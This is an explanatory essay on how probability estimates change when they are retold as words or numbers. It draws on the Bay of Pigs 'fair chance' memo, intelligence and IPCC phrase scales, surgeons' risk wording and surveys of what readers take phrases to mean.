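# How probability estimates change between numbers and words when they are retold

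## What an estimate consists of and how retelling can change it

A probability estimate is a number or range for how likely someone thinks an event is. For example, a weather forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain, or an analyst might put the probability that a suspect is in a certain house at 60% to 80%. People who pass an estimate on often replace the number with a probability phrase, such as "likely" or "a small chance". The listener then has to guess what number the phrase stands for, and the guess can be far from the original estimate. Psychologists study this problem in experiments, and doctors, climate scientists and intelligence agencies encounter it in their work. It also affects estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, which many people see only in commentary and headlines.

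### The "fair chance" of 1961

In early 1961 the CIA planned to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate the plan. On 3 February they sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a memorandum that listed many weaknesses but concluded, without giving a number, that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces had defeated them by the 19th.

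*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), a study of how foreign-policy officials handle uncertainty, describes how the phrase's author and its readers understood it. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, told the historian Peter Wyden some fifteen years later that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten. He had meant "fair" as a warning, much as a C on a test stands for fair work. McNamara recalled reading it that way. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, did not, and told investigators who asked about the phrase that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion.

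The three-in-ten figure rests on Gray's memory. The memorandum does not mention it, and its summing-up even gives a "favorable assessment" of the first, military stage. McNamara's testimony supports Gray, since he told the inquiry within weeks of the defeat that he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work. Shoup's answer counts against it. It is well documented that senior officials took the same two words in opposite senses, but less certain that the Chiefs had agreed on a figure, although *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports it as fact.

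The story itself has changed in retelling. Wyden gives Gray's estimate as three in ten, or 30%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a text that circulates on the Effective Altruism Forum and retells the episode from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, gives it as 25%, or odds of three to one against. Perhaps someone confused "three in ten" with "three to one".

The "fair chance" estimate was for a different plan from the one carried out, a larger change that gets less attention. The Chiefs were judging a landing near Trinidad, a port on Cuba's south coast. Kennedy then asked for a plan that would make the American role less visible, and in mid-March the CIA moved the landing about a hundred miles west, to swampland at the Bay of Pigs. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs called the new plan "feasible" but rated Trinidad's prospects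 higher, and warned that the new site's remoteness might limit support from the population.

### The parts of an estimate

For a stranger to use an estimate or check it later, it needs to include the event, the deadline, any condition the number depends on, the person or group who made it, the number or range, and the basis for the estimate.

In an invented example, an engineer named Ruth Haas writes: "If grid operators hand control to AI systems, I put the probability that such a system causes a national blackout of more than a week before 2041 at 5% to 10%. That is my own judgment after reading reports on past grid failures." Each row below shows a retelling that drops or changes one part of her estimate.

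| Part | In Haas's estimate | A retelling that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A national blackout of more than a week, caused by an AI system | "If operators hand over control, Haas sees a 5% to 10% chance of an AI disaster before 2041" |
| Deadline | Before 2041 | "Haas sees a 5% to 10% chance that AI systems in control of the grid cause a week-long national blackout" |
| Condition | If grid operators hand over control | "Haas sees a 5% to 10% chance that AI causes a week-long national blackout before 2041" |
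| Whose estimate | One engineer's | "Experts put the chance at 5% to 10%" |
| Number or range | 5% to 10% | "Haas warns that AI could black out a whole country" |
| Basis | Personal judgment after some reading | "Haas has calculated a 5% to 10% chance" |

Omitting the condition causes the largest measurable error here, although it looks like the most harmless omission. Suppose Haas thinks it 40% likely that operators will hand over control in time. Without a handover no such system can cause the blackout, so her overall probability is 0.4 times 5% to 10%, which is 2% to 4%. A retelling without the "if" overstates that probability two and a half times, even though every figure in it is hers.

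Dropping the deadline misleads readers in a different way, because they supply their own. Haas's upper figure covers about fourteen years. If the danger were the same every year, 10% over that period would be about 0.75% a year, so a reader who takes the 10% as a forecast for next year overestimates the risk by a factor of more than ten. Widening the event makes the number meaningless, because "an AI disaster" includes much more than blackouts and Haas gave no figure for the rest.

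The 1961 memorandum was weak in several of these parts before anyone retold it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set no date for "ultimate success". The basis they gave was thin, since their view of the exiles' fighting quality came from "second and third hand reports", and they asked for a team of officers to go and look. They also wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. The event they were estimating also changes within the document. In an annex, the "fair chance" applies only to holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and spark uprisings, which is one part of the mission, while in the conclusions it applies to the whole plan.

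Later retellers moved the parts again. An unnamed witness at the inquiry after the defeat, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, recalled that the Chiefs gave the force "a reasonable chance of establishing a lodgment", with ultimate success depending on uprisings. He kept the condition, but "fair" had become "reasonable" and the event had shrunk to getting ashore and staying there. (The department's editors think that Gray himself supplied the answers about the Chiefs.)

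The State Department's own historians changed the estimate more subtly. In their summary, the plan has a fair chance *if* significant local support develops within the first two days. In the memorandum, two days is how long the Cuban Army would need to bring substantial forces to the beachhead. The summary also omits the follow-on forces that could replace an uprising. The annex reads as though the Chiefs had already allowed for the doubt about popular support when they chose the word "fair". If they had, "fair" was their overall probability of success. In the historians' version, it is the probability of success once the uprising has come, so the overall chance must be lower.

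### Four quantities that share a percent sign

Haas's 10% is a probability, meaning one person's degree of belief that one event will happen. Retellers easily turn it into one of three other quantities, because all four are written the same way.

An average probability estimate is not the same as the share of people who expect the event. If a hundred engineers each give a blackout a 10% probability, the average is 10%, but none of them expects a blackout. If ten are certain that it will happen and ninety are certain that it won't, the average is also 10%, and 10% of the engineers do expect a blackout. The median, which is the middle estimate when all the estimates are put in order, is 10% in the first group and zero in the second. It is not a share of people either, which is easy to forget with surveys of AI researchers because their best-known results are medians.

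In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. As Friedman recounts it, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and the teams assigned to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30% or 40%. Other answers reportedly clustered around 70% or 80%. "Most of the advisers thought he was there" would have been correct, but it would have given little idea of the odds. Obama said at the time that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

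A frequency records how often something happens across many similar cases, such as a side effect in two of every hundred patients who take a drug. It supports a probability for the next patient if that patient resembles the others. There was no such record for exile invasions of Cuba, and Haas has none for AI blackouts. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review of the psychological research by Dhami and Mandel (2022), separates numbers that come from an outside source, such as a rate of past events, from numbers that express how sure a person feels. People tend to express the first kind as "there is an X% chance" and the second as "I am X% certain". A reteller who changes Haas's "I put the probability at" to "there is a" therefore makes her judgment look like a measured rate.

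Confidence is how good a basis someone thinks they have for an estimate. Friedman and colleagues illustrate how it differs from probability with a fair coin. Most people would give heads a probability of 50%, with high confidence. Haas, by contrast, may have little confidence in her 5% to 10% because the evidence is sparse. A careless listener may then report that she has "little confidence" that AI will cause a blackout, which sounds as if she thinks a blackout is unlikely, when she was describing the evidence.

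Intelligence agencies blur probability and confidence in print. In January 2017 the US agencies assessed that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The same document included a scale of probability phrases, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments use none of them. Readers had to either treat the confidence levels as probabilities or go without a probability estimate.

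### Number to phrase, phrase to number

In much retelling of estimates, a speaker turns a number into a phrase, and a listener who has only the phrase turns it back into a number. The second number can differ from the first. Gray remembered 30% and wrote "fair chance". Some sixty years later, participants in a workshop run by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, put numbers on the phrase that ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. Because these numbers come from people in different centuries, the comparison illustrates how retelling can change an estimate but does not show what Kennedy's circle thought.

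Putting a number into words loses some precision even when speaker and listener agree on what the phrases mean. Friedman and colleagues treat each vocabulary as dividing the scale from 0% to 100% into bins. Whole percentages give 101 bins, and the official phrases of the US intelligence agencies give seven. The three confidence levels work as three bins, and verbs such as "we judge" as only two, because readers can infer little more from them than that a claim is probably true. With seven equal bins, 30% falls in the bin from about 29% to 43%, and a listener who takes the middle of that bin would convert the phrase back to about 36%.

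If that listener retells the estimate with the same vocabulary, 36% falls in the same bin and comes back as 36% again. A retelling chain (a series of people or programs, each repeating what the one before said) therefore loses precision only once if everyone shares a vocabulary. When vocabularies differ from person to person, the estimate keeps changing. Someone who hears "fair chance" as 60% may pass it on as "likely", which the next listener then has to interpret. This matters in practice because, as Dhami and Mandel point out, analysts working on problems that develop over time build on earlier assessments, and a misreading of one can compound in the next.

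### Drift and fair summary

A retold estimate has drifted when someone who has only the retelling would come away with a different belief about how likely the event is, what the event is, or whose view it is and on what grounds. Turning 9.7% into "about one in ten" is harmless, and so is leaving out Haas's reading list, provided the reteller still presents the figure as her judgment. Turning "5% to 10%" into "10%" is drift, and so is replacing Haas with "experts". Dhami and Mandel say that any format must at least keep probabilities in their original order. A reteller breaks this rule by describing one person's 10% in words that sound stronger than those used for another person's 30%.

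Replacing a numerical estimate with a phrase can discard useful information. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament that the US government sponsored. They rounded the forecasters' numbers into bins that matched common phrases and scored the results against what happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The US National Intelligence Council, however, defended its phrases in 2007 on the ground that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". On that view, "unlikely" is a more honest report of a vague belief, and a retelling that drops the number removes only false precision. It is unclear how much the test applies to an analyst who has only ever thought in words, because the forecasters entered numbers from the start. But if an estimate began as a number, whoever drops the number should have to justify doing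 so.

Giving a different estimate of one's own is disagreement, not drift. On 17 February 1961 Richard Bissell, the CIA official behind the invasion plan, wrote a paper in its favour, which Friedman cites as an instance of the agency using the Chiefs' "fair chance" to promote the plan. According to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation, which dates the paper two days later, Bissell wrote that the exile force "has a good chance of overthrowing" Castro. That was his own estimate, and it would have been drift only if he had attributed it to the Chiefs. An estimate can also drift with no change of wording. Anyone who repeated "a fair chance" in April, correctly attributed to the Chiefs, was applying to the Bay of Pigs a judgment that they had made about Trinidad.

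## How speakers turn a number into a phrase

General Gray later said he had odds of about three in ten in mind when he wrote "a fair chance". Research on why people replace numbers with words goes back to a small study. *Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) asked four basketball experts to predict events such as a particular team's victory. Three of them put 25 of 26 predictions into words, while the fourth almost always used numbers. Twenty-one ordinary people who played the expert's part used words about two-thirds of the time. Listeners preferred numbers, a mismatch psychologists call the preference paradox. In a later study by Wallsten and colleagues (1993), 45% of participants said they usually preferred words when giving their own opinions, but 70% wanted numbers from other people.

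### Reasons for choosing a word

Juanchich and Sirota (2020), in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, reviewed explanations for why speakers might choose words over numbers. One is that words are easier to use. Children learn "maybe" at about four and a half and "likely" at about six, but "percent" only at about eight, and an adult may still find it quicker to say that rain is likely than to settle on 70%. Some researchers add that words for uncertainty fit human thinking better because they are much older than probability theory, which dates from the 17th century. Juanchich and Sirota found no data to support this additional claim.

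Speakers may also want to avoid sounding more exact than they are, which was the National Intelligence Council's defence of its phrases. In an experiment by Olson and Budescu (1997), people gave numbers nine times out of ten for the chance that a spinner would stop on white, when they could see its coloured areas, but six times out of ten for the chance that they had answered an almanac question correctly. Speakers can be vague in numbers too, as Ruth Haas is when she writes "5% to 10%". Du and colleagues (2013) offered people a choice between a word such as "possible" and a range such as 30% to 40%, and most took the range. A wish to admit vagueness therefore better explains why someone avoids "7%" than why they avoid numbers altogether.

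Speakers sometimes choose a phrase over a number for reasons that have little to do with probability, such as politeness. A manager who says "I may have to let you go" is breaking bad news gently. Telling the employee that there is a 25% chance of dismissal would sound absurd, even if the manager had that figure in mind. If the employee repeats the sentence to someone who doesn't know how much the manager softened it, that person may misjudge the risk.

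Finally, a forecaster who says "likely" is hard to prove wrong, so speakers may choose words over numbers because they fear blame. Erev and Cohen tested this by giving some listeners a financial stake in the forecasts. The experts did not use words more often when listeners had money to lose. This is evidence against that explanation, but with so few experts, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

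There is better evidence that people choose vague words when they benefit from being vague. Erev, Wallsten and Neal (1991) had an adviser describe a spinner to three people who then bet on where it would stop. Some advisers earned money only if all three won, so they wanted everyone to make the same bet. Others earned money if at least one won, so they gained if the three spread their bets. The second group used vague phrases more often. Most descriptions in both groups were still numerical, presumably because anyone could see how much of the spinner each colour covered.

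### How strong the preference is

That last result is one reason Juanchich and Sirota doubted that people generally prefer words. They also objected that many earlier studies had asked people to choose between an exact percentage and a loose phrase, so nobody could tell whether participants disliked numbers or precision. Their own three experiments let people express uncertainty however they wished.

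In one study, 55 people helped an interviewer with quiz questions by answering aloud. The questions were about knowledge (is Reynes a small village in France?), what a person would do (would someone give blood if a neighbour asked?) or chance (would a die show an even number?). Participants answered in words rather than numbers 83% of the time for the knowledge questions and 75% for the questions about people, but only 36% for the chance questions. About 200 people who wrote their answers online showed the same pattern, using words 70%, 66% and 30% of the time, respectively.

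The third experiment is closest to retelling an estimate, because the 220 participants already had the number. A pie chart showed them that each event had a probability of 25% or 50%, and nearly all of them could read the figure correctly. They still used words instead of a number in 42% of their answers.

The 42% may not carry over to other estimates, because a half and a quarter are unusually easy to say and the experiment included nothing as small as 1%. The coders also counted any answer containing a figure as numerical, even if it included a probability phrase. Juanchich and Sirota conclude that the type of uncertainty still mattered when everyone had an exact number. The evidence for this is weak, because the overall test missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .104) and only two of the pairwise comparisons passed it (p = .024 and p = .048).

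Doctors often have real figures to pass on, since hospitals and drug trials count complications, but they vary in whether they use numbers or words. In 73% of 70 recorded consultations about heart risk, the family doctor described the risk in words alone. In recordings of breast cancer genetic counselling, 36% of risk statements combined words and numbers, 34% used only words and 30% only numbers. In one survey, most Japanese general practitioners said they preferred numbers. Dhami and Mandel report that doctors' preference for words weakens when the side effect is more serious.

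### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

A speaker who decides to use words must then choose a phrase, and phrases for the same probability can draw attention to opposite outcomes. Psychologists call this the direction of a phrase. "There is a small chance of a blackout" draws attention to the blackout happening, while "a blackout is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Both are fair descriptions of a 10% probability, but a regulator who hears the first is more likely to ask what could cause the blackout and whether to pay for manual back-up controls, while one who hears the second may move on to the next item.

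Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, showed that a phrase's direction can change decisions. In one scenario, a friend with migraine was considering a costly new treatment and asked the participant for advice. Some participants learned that doctors thought there was "some possibility" that it would help, others that it was "quite uncertain". People who put numbers on the two phrases gave them about the same probability, yet participants were much more willing to recommend the treatment after "some possibility". A check that compared only the numbers listeners took from the phrases would therefore have found no drift.

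Direction also affects how people judge a forecast afterwards. Teigen and Brun (2003) found that, for good outcomes, people rated positive phrases such as "probable" and "possible" as more optimistic than negative ones such as "not certain" and "doubtful". If the event then happened, people judged a forecaster who had used a positive phrase as more correct than one who had used a negative phrase, even when both phrases conveyed the same probability.

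The same work helps explain how speakers choose between positive and negative phrases. People described an applicant's chances of getting into a university with positive phrases when the experimenters gave the number of students it would accept, and with negative phrases when they gave the number it would reject, although the odds were the same. Someone retelling Haas's estimate may therefore say "a small chance of a blackout" or "a blackout is unlikely" depending on whether the conversation has been about failures or about the grid's good record, without intending to argue for anything.

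Dhami and Mandel explain that listeners also infer what a speaker expected earlier from the choice between a positive and a negative phrase. "There is now a chance" suggests that the odds have risen, and "it is no longer certain" suggests that they have fallen, even if both speakers now think the probability is 50%. Framing affects numbers too (a 90% survival rate sounds better than a 10% death rate), but "10%" on its own sways a listener less than "there is now a chance" or "it is no longer certain".

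### What surgeons say and what patients hear

Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons in higher training for *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*. The survey took place at a training day for the London region in November 2019. When telling patients about risks, 57% said they mostly used words and 35% mostly used numbers.

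The surgeons then listed every probability phrase they used with patients. They gave 84 different phrases, 56 of which were listed by only one surgeon. "Rare" was listed most often, by 33 surgeons, followed by "common" (25), "unlikely" (19), "uncommon" (15) and "very rare" (14). Two of these surgeons could easily describe the same risk to a patient in different words.

A month later, 44 surgeons from the same training programme gave a lowest, highest and best number for each of the ten most popular phrases. Sixty laypeople, imagining themselves as patients awaiting surgery, did the same online. The laypeople's best estimates were higher than the surgeons' for all ten phrases. The laypeople also gave wider ranges for phrases at the low end of the scale. Their typical gap between lowest and highest figures was 5 percentage points for "rare" and 10 for "unlikely", compared with 1.5 and 3 for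 the surgeons. For "likely", however, the surgeons' range was twice as wide as the laypeople's.

About a fifth of the surgeons' answers were missing or unusable, often because they wrote a number without saying whether it was a percentage or a "1 in" figure. The difference between the groups still held for every phrase when Harris and colleagues used all the usable answers. If it also holds in a clinic, surgeons who say "rare" are frightening some patients more than they intend, and a few of those patients may refuse operations they would otherwise have accepted. Patients in a real consultation can ask "how rare?", which would reduce the problem somewhat.

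Harris and colleagues had hoped to fix this by building a better set of phrases from laypeople's own usage. They asked 94 laypeople to write a phrase for each of ten probabilities from 0.01% to 60%, roughly the range the surgeons had in mind. Only 14 people used ten different phrases. Agreement was highest at 0.5%, where 26 people wrote "unlikely". But 17 people also wrote "unlikely" for 0.2%, and 18 wrote it for 10%, a risk fifty times as large. At 20%, nine people wrote "likely" and nine wrote "unlikely".

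The example phrase that everyone saw before starting probably inflated those counts. It was "likely" for half the participants and "unlikely" for the other half, and some people may simply have reused it. That would not explain why so few could find ten distinct phrases. The researchers abandoned the planned fourth study, which would have tested the new vocabulary, because no such vocabulary had emerged.

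### Official scales as sets of bins

The laypeople who wrote "unlikely" for both 0.2% and 10% were sorting numbers into a few bins. Official scales do the same but publish the boundaries of each bin. Two of the best known come from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a 2015 set of standards for US intelligence analysts, and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

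| ICD 203 phrase | Range | IPCC phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
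| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The IPCC also lets its authors use "extremely likely" for 95–100%, "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, and "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%.

The intelligence bins meet only at their edges, whereas most of the IPCC's bins sit inside one another, so an event with a probability of 0.5% is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". An IPCC author who calls it "unlikely" is correct, but a reader will probably assume that no stronger phrase applies. The table below gives the narrowest of the seven main IPCC phrases that fits each estimate.

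| Estimate | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost no chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 5% | Almost no chance or very unlikely (on the boundary) | Very unlikely |
| 10% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 19% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 10–20% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

On the intelligence scale, 6% and 19% get the same phrase, although 19% is more than three times as high. On the IPCC scale, "very unlikely" stops at 10%, so someone with an estimate of 10–20% has to use "unlikely".

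Mixing the scales distorts estimates more than using either one alone. If a climate scientist describes a 10–20% probability as "unlikely", an intelligence analyst who converts the word back to a number using ICD 203 gets 20–45%, which begins where the scientist's range ends. If an analyst describes 19% as "very unlikely", a reader who knows the IPCC scale takes it to mean at most 10%. Both examples assume that readers apply an official range, which trials have put in doubt.

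In medicine, the European Union's labels for side effects, which Harris and colleagues reproduce, define "very common" as affecting more than 10% of patients. A side effect with a 19% chance is therefore "very common" in a drug leaflet, although an event with the same chance is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report. The words depend on what is normal in the field, since a drug that harmed one patient in five would be alarming, while an analyst may often work on questions that could go either way. The British drug regulator advised that leaflets should use these labels only alongside the figures.

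### What rounding costs

Simple arithmetic shows how much accuracy a bin can lose. The Brier score, a common way of marking forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster announces *q*, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

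The first term on the right is unavoidable because the event itself is uncertain. The second is the error added by announcing *q* instead of *p*. If a speaker turns 19% into "very unlikely" and the listener takes it to mean 12.5%, the middle of the ICD 203 bin, the added error is 0.065², or about 0.004.

For a perfect forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the unavoidable part of the score averages about 0.167. Sorting the forecasts into equal bins and reading each one as the midpoint of its bin makes the average score 12.5% worse with two bins, 5.6% worse with three, and 1% worse with seven. By this measure, a reader loses a lot when an analyst writes just "we judge" and very little when the analyst uses a seven-phrase scale that the reader knows.

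Rounding made the tournament forecasts less accurate in the test by Friedman, Baker and colleagues. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, questions about the near future or one particular scoring method. If the forecasters' finer distinctions had been only noise, rounding would not have reduced accuracy and might even have improved it. So although real forecasters are imperfect, at least some of the detail lost by using phrases reflected knowledge.

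In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that giving their own probability estimates as numbers made the professionals more overconfident, particularly the poorest estimators. Those who received probabilities as numbers, however, were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of precise numbers had feared. An agency could reasonably conclude that its analysts need training before they put numbers in reports, but it would be odd to conclude that readers are better off without them.

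The Brier score also barely penalizes the errors that matter most for rare disasters. Suppose a complication happens in one operation in ten thousand, and a patient takes "rare" to mean 1%. The patient's figure is a hundred times too high, but the penalty is only about 0.0001, far smaller than the penalty for turning 19% into 12.5%. A scale can therefore score well on a large set of ordinary forecasts and still be useless for small risks. ICD 203 has no phrase for anything below 1%, and the IPCC has one phrase for everything from 1% down to zero.

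## How readers turn a phrase back into a number

An official scale helps only readers who know and use it. Other readers judge for themselves what number a phrase means, and in 1951 Sherman Kent discovered by accident how much their numbers could differ. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, a CIA group that drafted forecasts on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. That March the board judged that an attack on Yugoslavia, which had fallen out with Stalin, "should be considered a serious possibility" that year.

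A few days later, as Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

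The board members had worked on that sentence together and approved it. Their disagreement over its meaning shook Kent more than the chairman's misreading, because this was the board's 29th estimate and they might have been agreeing on the wording but not the meaning for five months. Kent wrote about this some thirteen years later, and his colleagues had given their odds only after the estimate went out, so the exact figures may be somewhat unreliable.

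In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the US. He asked them to mark, in steps of ten, the odds that each of 41 expressions conveyed. He counted a phrase as agreed if at least 70% of people came within 10 points of the most frequent answer. "Serious possibility" fell well short of that threshold. The analysts' most frequent answer was 60%, but only 49% of them came within 10 points of it, and answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. The policy officers' most frequent answer was higher, at 70%, although in 1951 the policy side had read the phrase as lower than Kent did.

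More than 5,000 people have taken an online quiz that the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The numbers they gave for "realistic possibility" had a wider spread than those for any other phrase in the quiz. British officials define the phrase as a 40% to 50% chance.

### Kent's chart

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then gave up because the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support or readers could follow. The second version started from the numbers and had five bands:

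| Phrase | Kent's odds |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The bands leave gaps, so an analyst with an estimate of 15% had no phrase to use. Kent also listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% in his chart, but he defined "unlikely" as a 25% chance in his note to readers.

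The agencies never adopted the chart. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was forcing false precision on ordinary language. He disagreed, but conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully he chose his words.

A later test with military officers suggests he was right about readers. *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019) retells it from a handbook that Scott Barclay and colleagues wrote for the US Department of Defense. Twenty-three NATO officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia" and gave a number for each. Only the probability phrase changed between sentences. Barclay concluded that the officers were not using Kent's scale, even though they were familiar with it.

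The chart has changed in retelling. Fagen-Ulmschneider's reproduction lists "could", "may" and "might" as equivalents of "probable", at about 75%. Kent put them under "possible", a word he wanted to reserve for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

### Averages and individual readers

Probability phrases have stable meanings on average, although Kent's story seems to show otherwise. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average numbers that people gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions differed only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought an official list of meanings might work. The main exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people.

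They also found that adding "very" or a negative prefix such as "un-" moves a phrase about halfway to the nearest end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points short of certainty, so "very likely" should be 15 points short, at 85%.

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. They kept the 35 expressions that at least four of the articles covered. The average estimates were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", and they concluded that there was a common vocabulary across studies. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain. Some studies presented the phrases in a medical or banking context, others gave no context, and only one asked patients.

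An average can be precise even when readers disagree. "Perhaps" averaged 50% in the pooled data, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 57%. That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range in which most readers place "perhaps", and someone building a translation table from pooled averages can easily confuse the two.

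Averages are also less reliable near the ends of the scale. Vogel and colleagues' 7% for "impossible" is well above the 1% in Mosteller and Youtz. Nobody can answer below zero, so a few stray high answers raise the average, with no equally low ones to offset them. Medians are less sensitive to stray answers.

In an updated version of the NATO test, Fagen-Ulmschneider asked his social media contacts to put a number on 17 phrases, and 123 people answered, most of them undergraduates. Sileo and Moens (2022) reprinted the median answers in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* and used them as the correct answers when they tested language models. The table below shows several of the medians. Among the others, "very good chance" was 80%, "we believe" 75%, "about even" 50%, "probably not" 25%, "we doubt" 20%, "little chance" and "improbable" 10%,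 and "almost no chance" 2%.

*Variability in the interpretation of probability phrases used in Dutch news articles* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2020) is the largest of these surveys with a published range for every phrase. It covered 29 expressions that were common on a popular news site. Between July and November 2018, 881 native speakers of Dutch used a slider to give each one a percentage. The phrases appeared in everyday sentences with little background, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked", so that people's own expectations would have little effect on their answers.

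| Phrase | Most frequent answer, US intelligence analysts (Wark) | Median, mostly US students (Fagen-Ulmschneider) | Middle half of the students' answers | Middle 90% of Dutch answers (Willems and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90% | 95% | 90–98% | 71–98% |
| Highly or very likely | 90% | 90% | 80–95% | 70–95% |
| Probably | 75% | 70% | 60–75% | 57–91% |
| Likely | 70% | 70% | 65–75% | 57–91% |
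| Better than even | 60% | 60% | 55–60% | — |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20% | 10–30% | 3–36% |
| Slight or low chance | 10% | 10% | 10–20% | 5–32% |
| Highly or very unlikely | — | 5% | 5–10% | 2–26% |

(Dutch uses one word, *waarschijnlijk*, for both "likely" and "probably", so those two rows share a range.)

US intelligence analysts in the 1960s and students in 2019 gave almost the same typical answers. But the ranges are wide, particularly in the last column, which leaves out only the most extreme tenth of answers. Suppose Ruth Haas, the invented engineer, thinks a blackout has a 10% probability, and a colleague passes this on as "unlikely". If the listeners resemble the Dutch participants, they will take it to mean 16% on average, but one in twenty will think of 3% or less, and one in twenty of 36% or more.

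The column for the middle half of answers makes agreement look better than it is, because it leaves out the other half. In the student survey, half of the answers for "almost no chance" lay between 1% and 5%. Sileo and Moens nevertheless give that phrase a margin of 17 points, apparently the standard deviation, so a few people must have given very high figures. They may have misread the question, but people also misread phrases outside surveys.

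Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule fits these newer figures fairly well. For "highly likely", it predicts 85%, and the students' median was 90%. For "highly unlikely", it predicts 10%, and their median was 5%. Both predictions are five points off, which matters little at 90% but makes the low estimate twice the students' median.

### Statisticians and laypeople

In a study by Willems and colleagues, 226 participants said that they were statisticians or ran statistical analyses at least monthly. Their average estimate for each phrase never differed by more than four percentage points from that of the other 655 participants. Statisticians seemed to agree with each other slightly more than laypeople did on extreme phrases such as "very likely" and "almost never", but not on phrases nearer the middle.

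Both groups came from the researchers' Twitter followers and the mailing lists of statistical societies, and 58% of the non-statisticians had a university education. A broader sample of laypeople might have differed more from the statisticians and would probably have disagreed more among themselves.

The trainee surgeons whom Harris and colleagues surveyed did differ from laypeople, giving lower numbers for all ten phrases. This may be because surgeons share a set of familiar risks, while statisticians as a group do not. Knowing how to calculate with 20% does not tell a statistician what number another person means by "unlikely".

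### Turning a phrase around

Readers' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" do not add up to 100%, even though an event that is unlikely to happen is logically likely not to happen. In the Dutch survey, "likely" averaged 75% and "unlikely" 16%, a total of 91%. Willems and colleagues found the same mismatch when they added up individual people's answers. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), had already found that readers put positive English phrases closer to 50% than the corresponding negative ones, except for phrases built on the word "chance".

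A reteller can therefore change the number readers infer by describing the opposite outcome. If Haas's colleague says "a blackout is unlikely", the average Dutch reader thinks of a 16% risk. If he says "the grid will likely hold", the same reader thinks of a 75% chance, which implies a 25% risk of a blackout.

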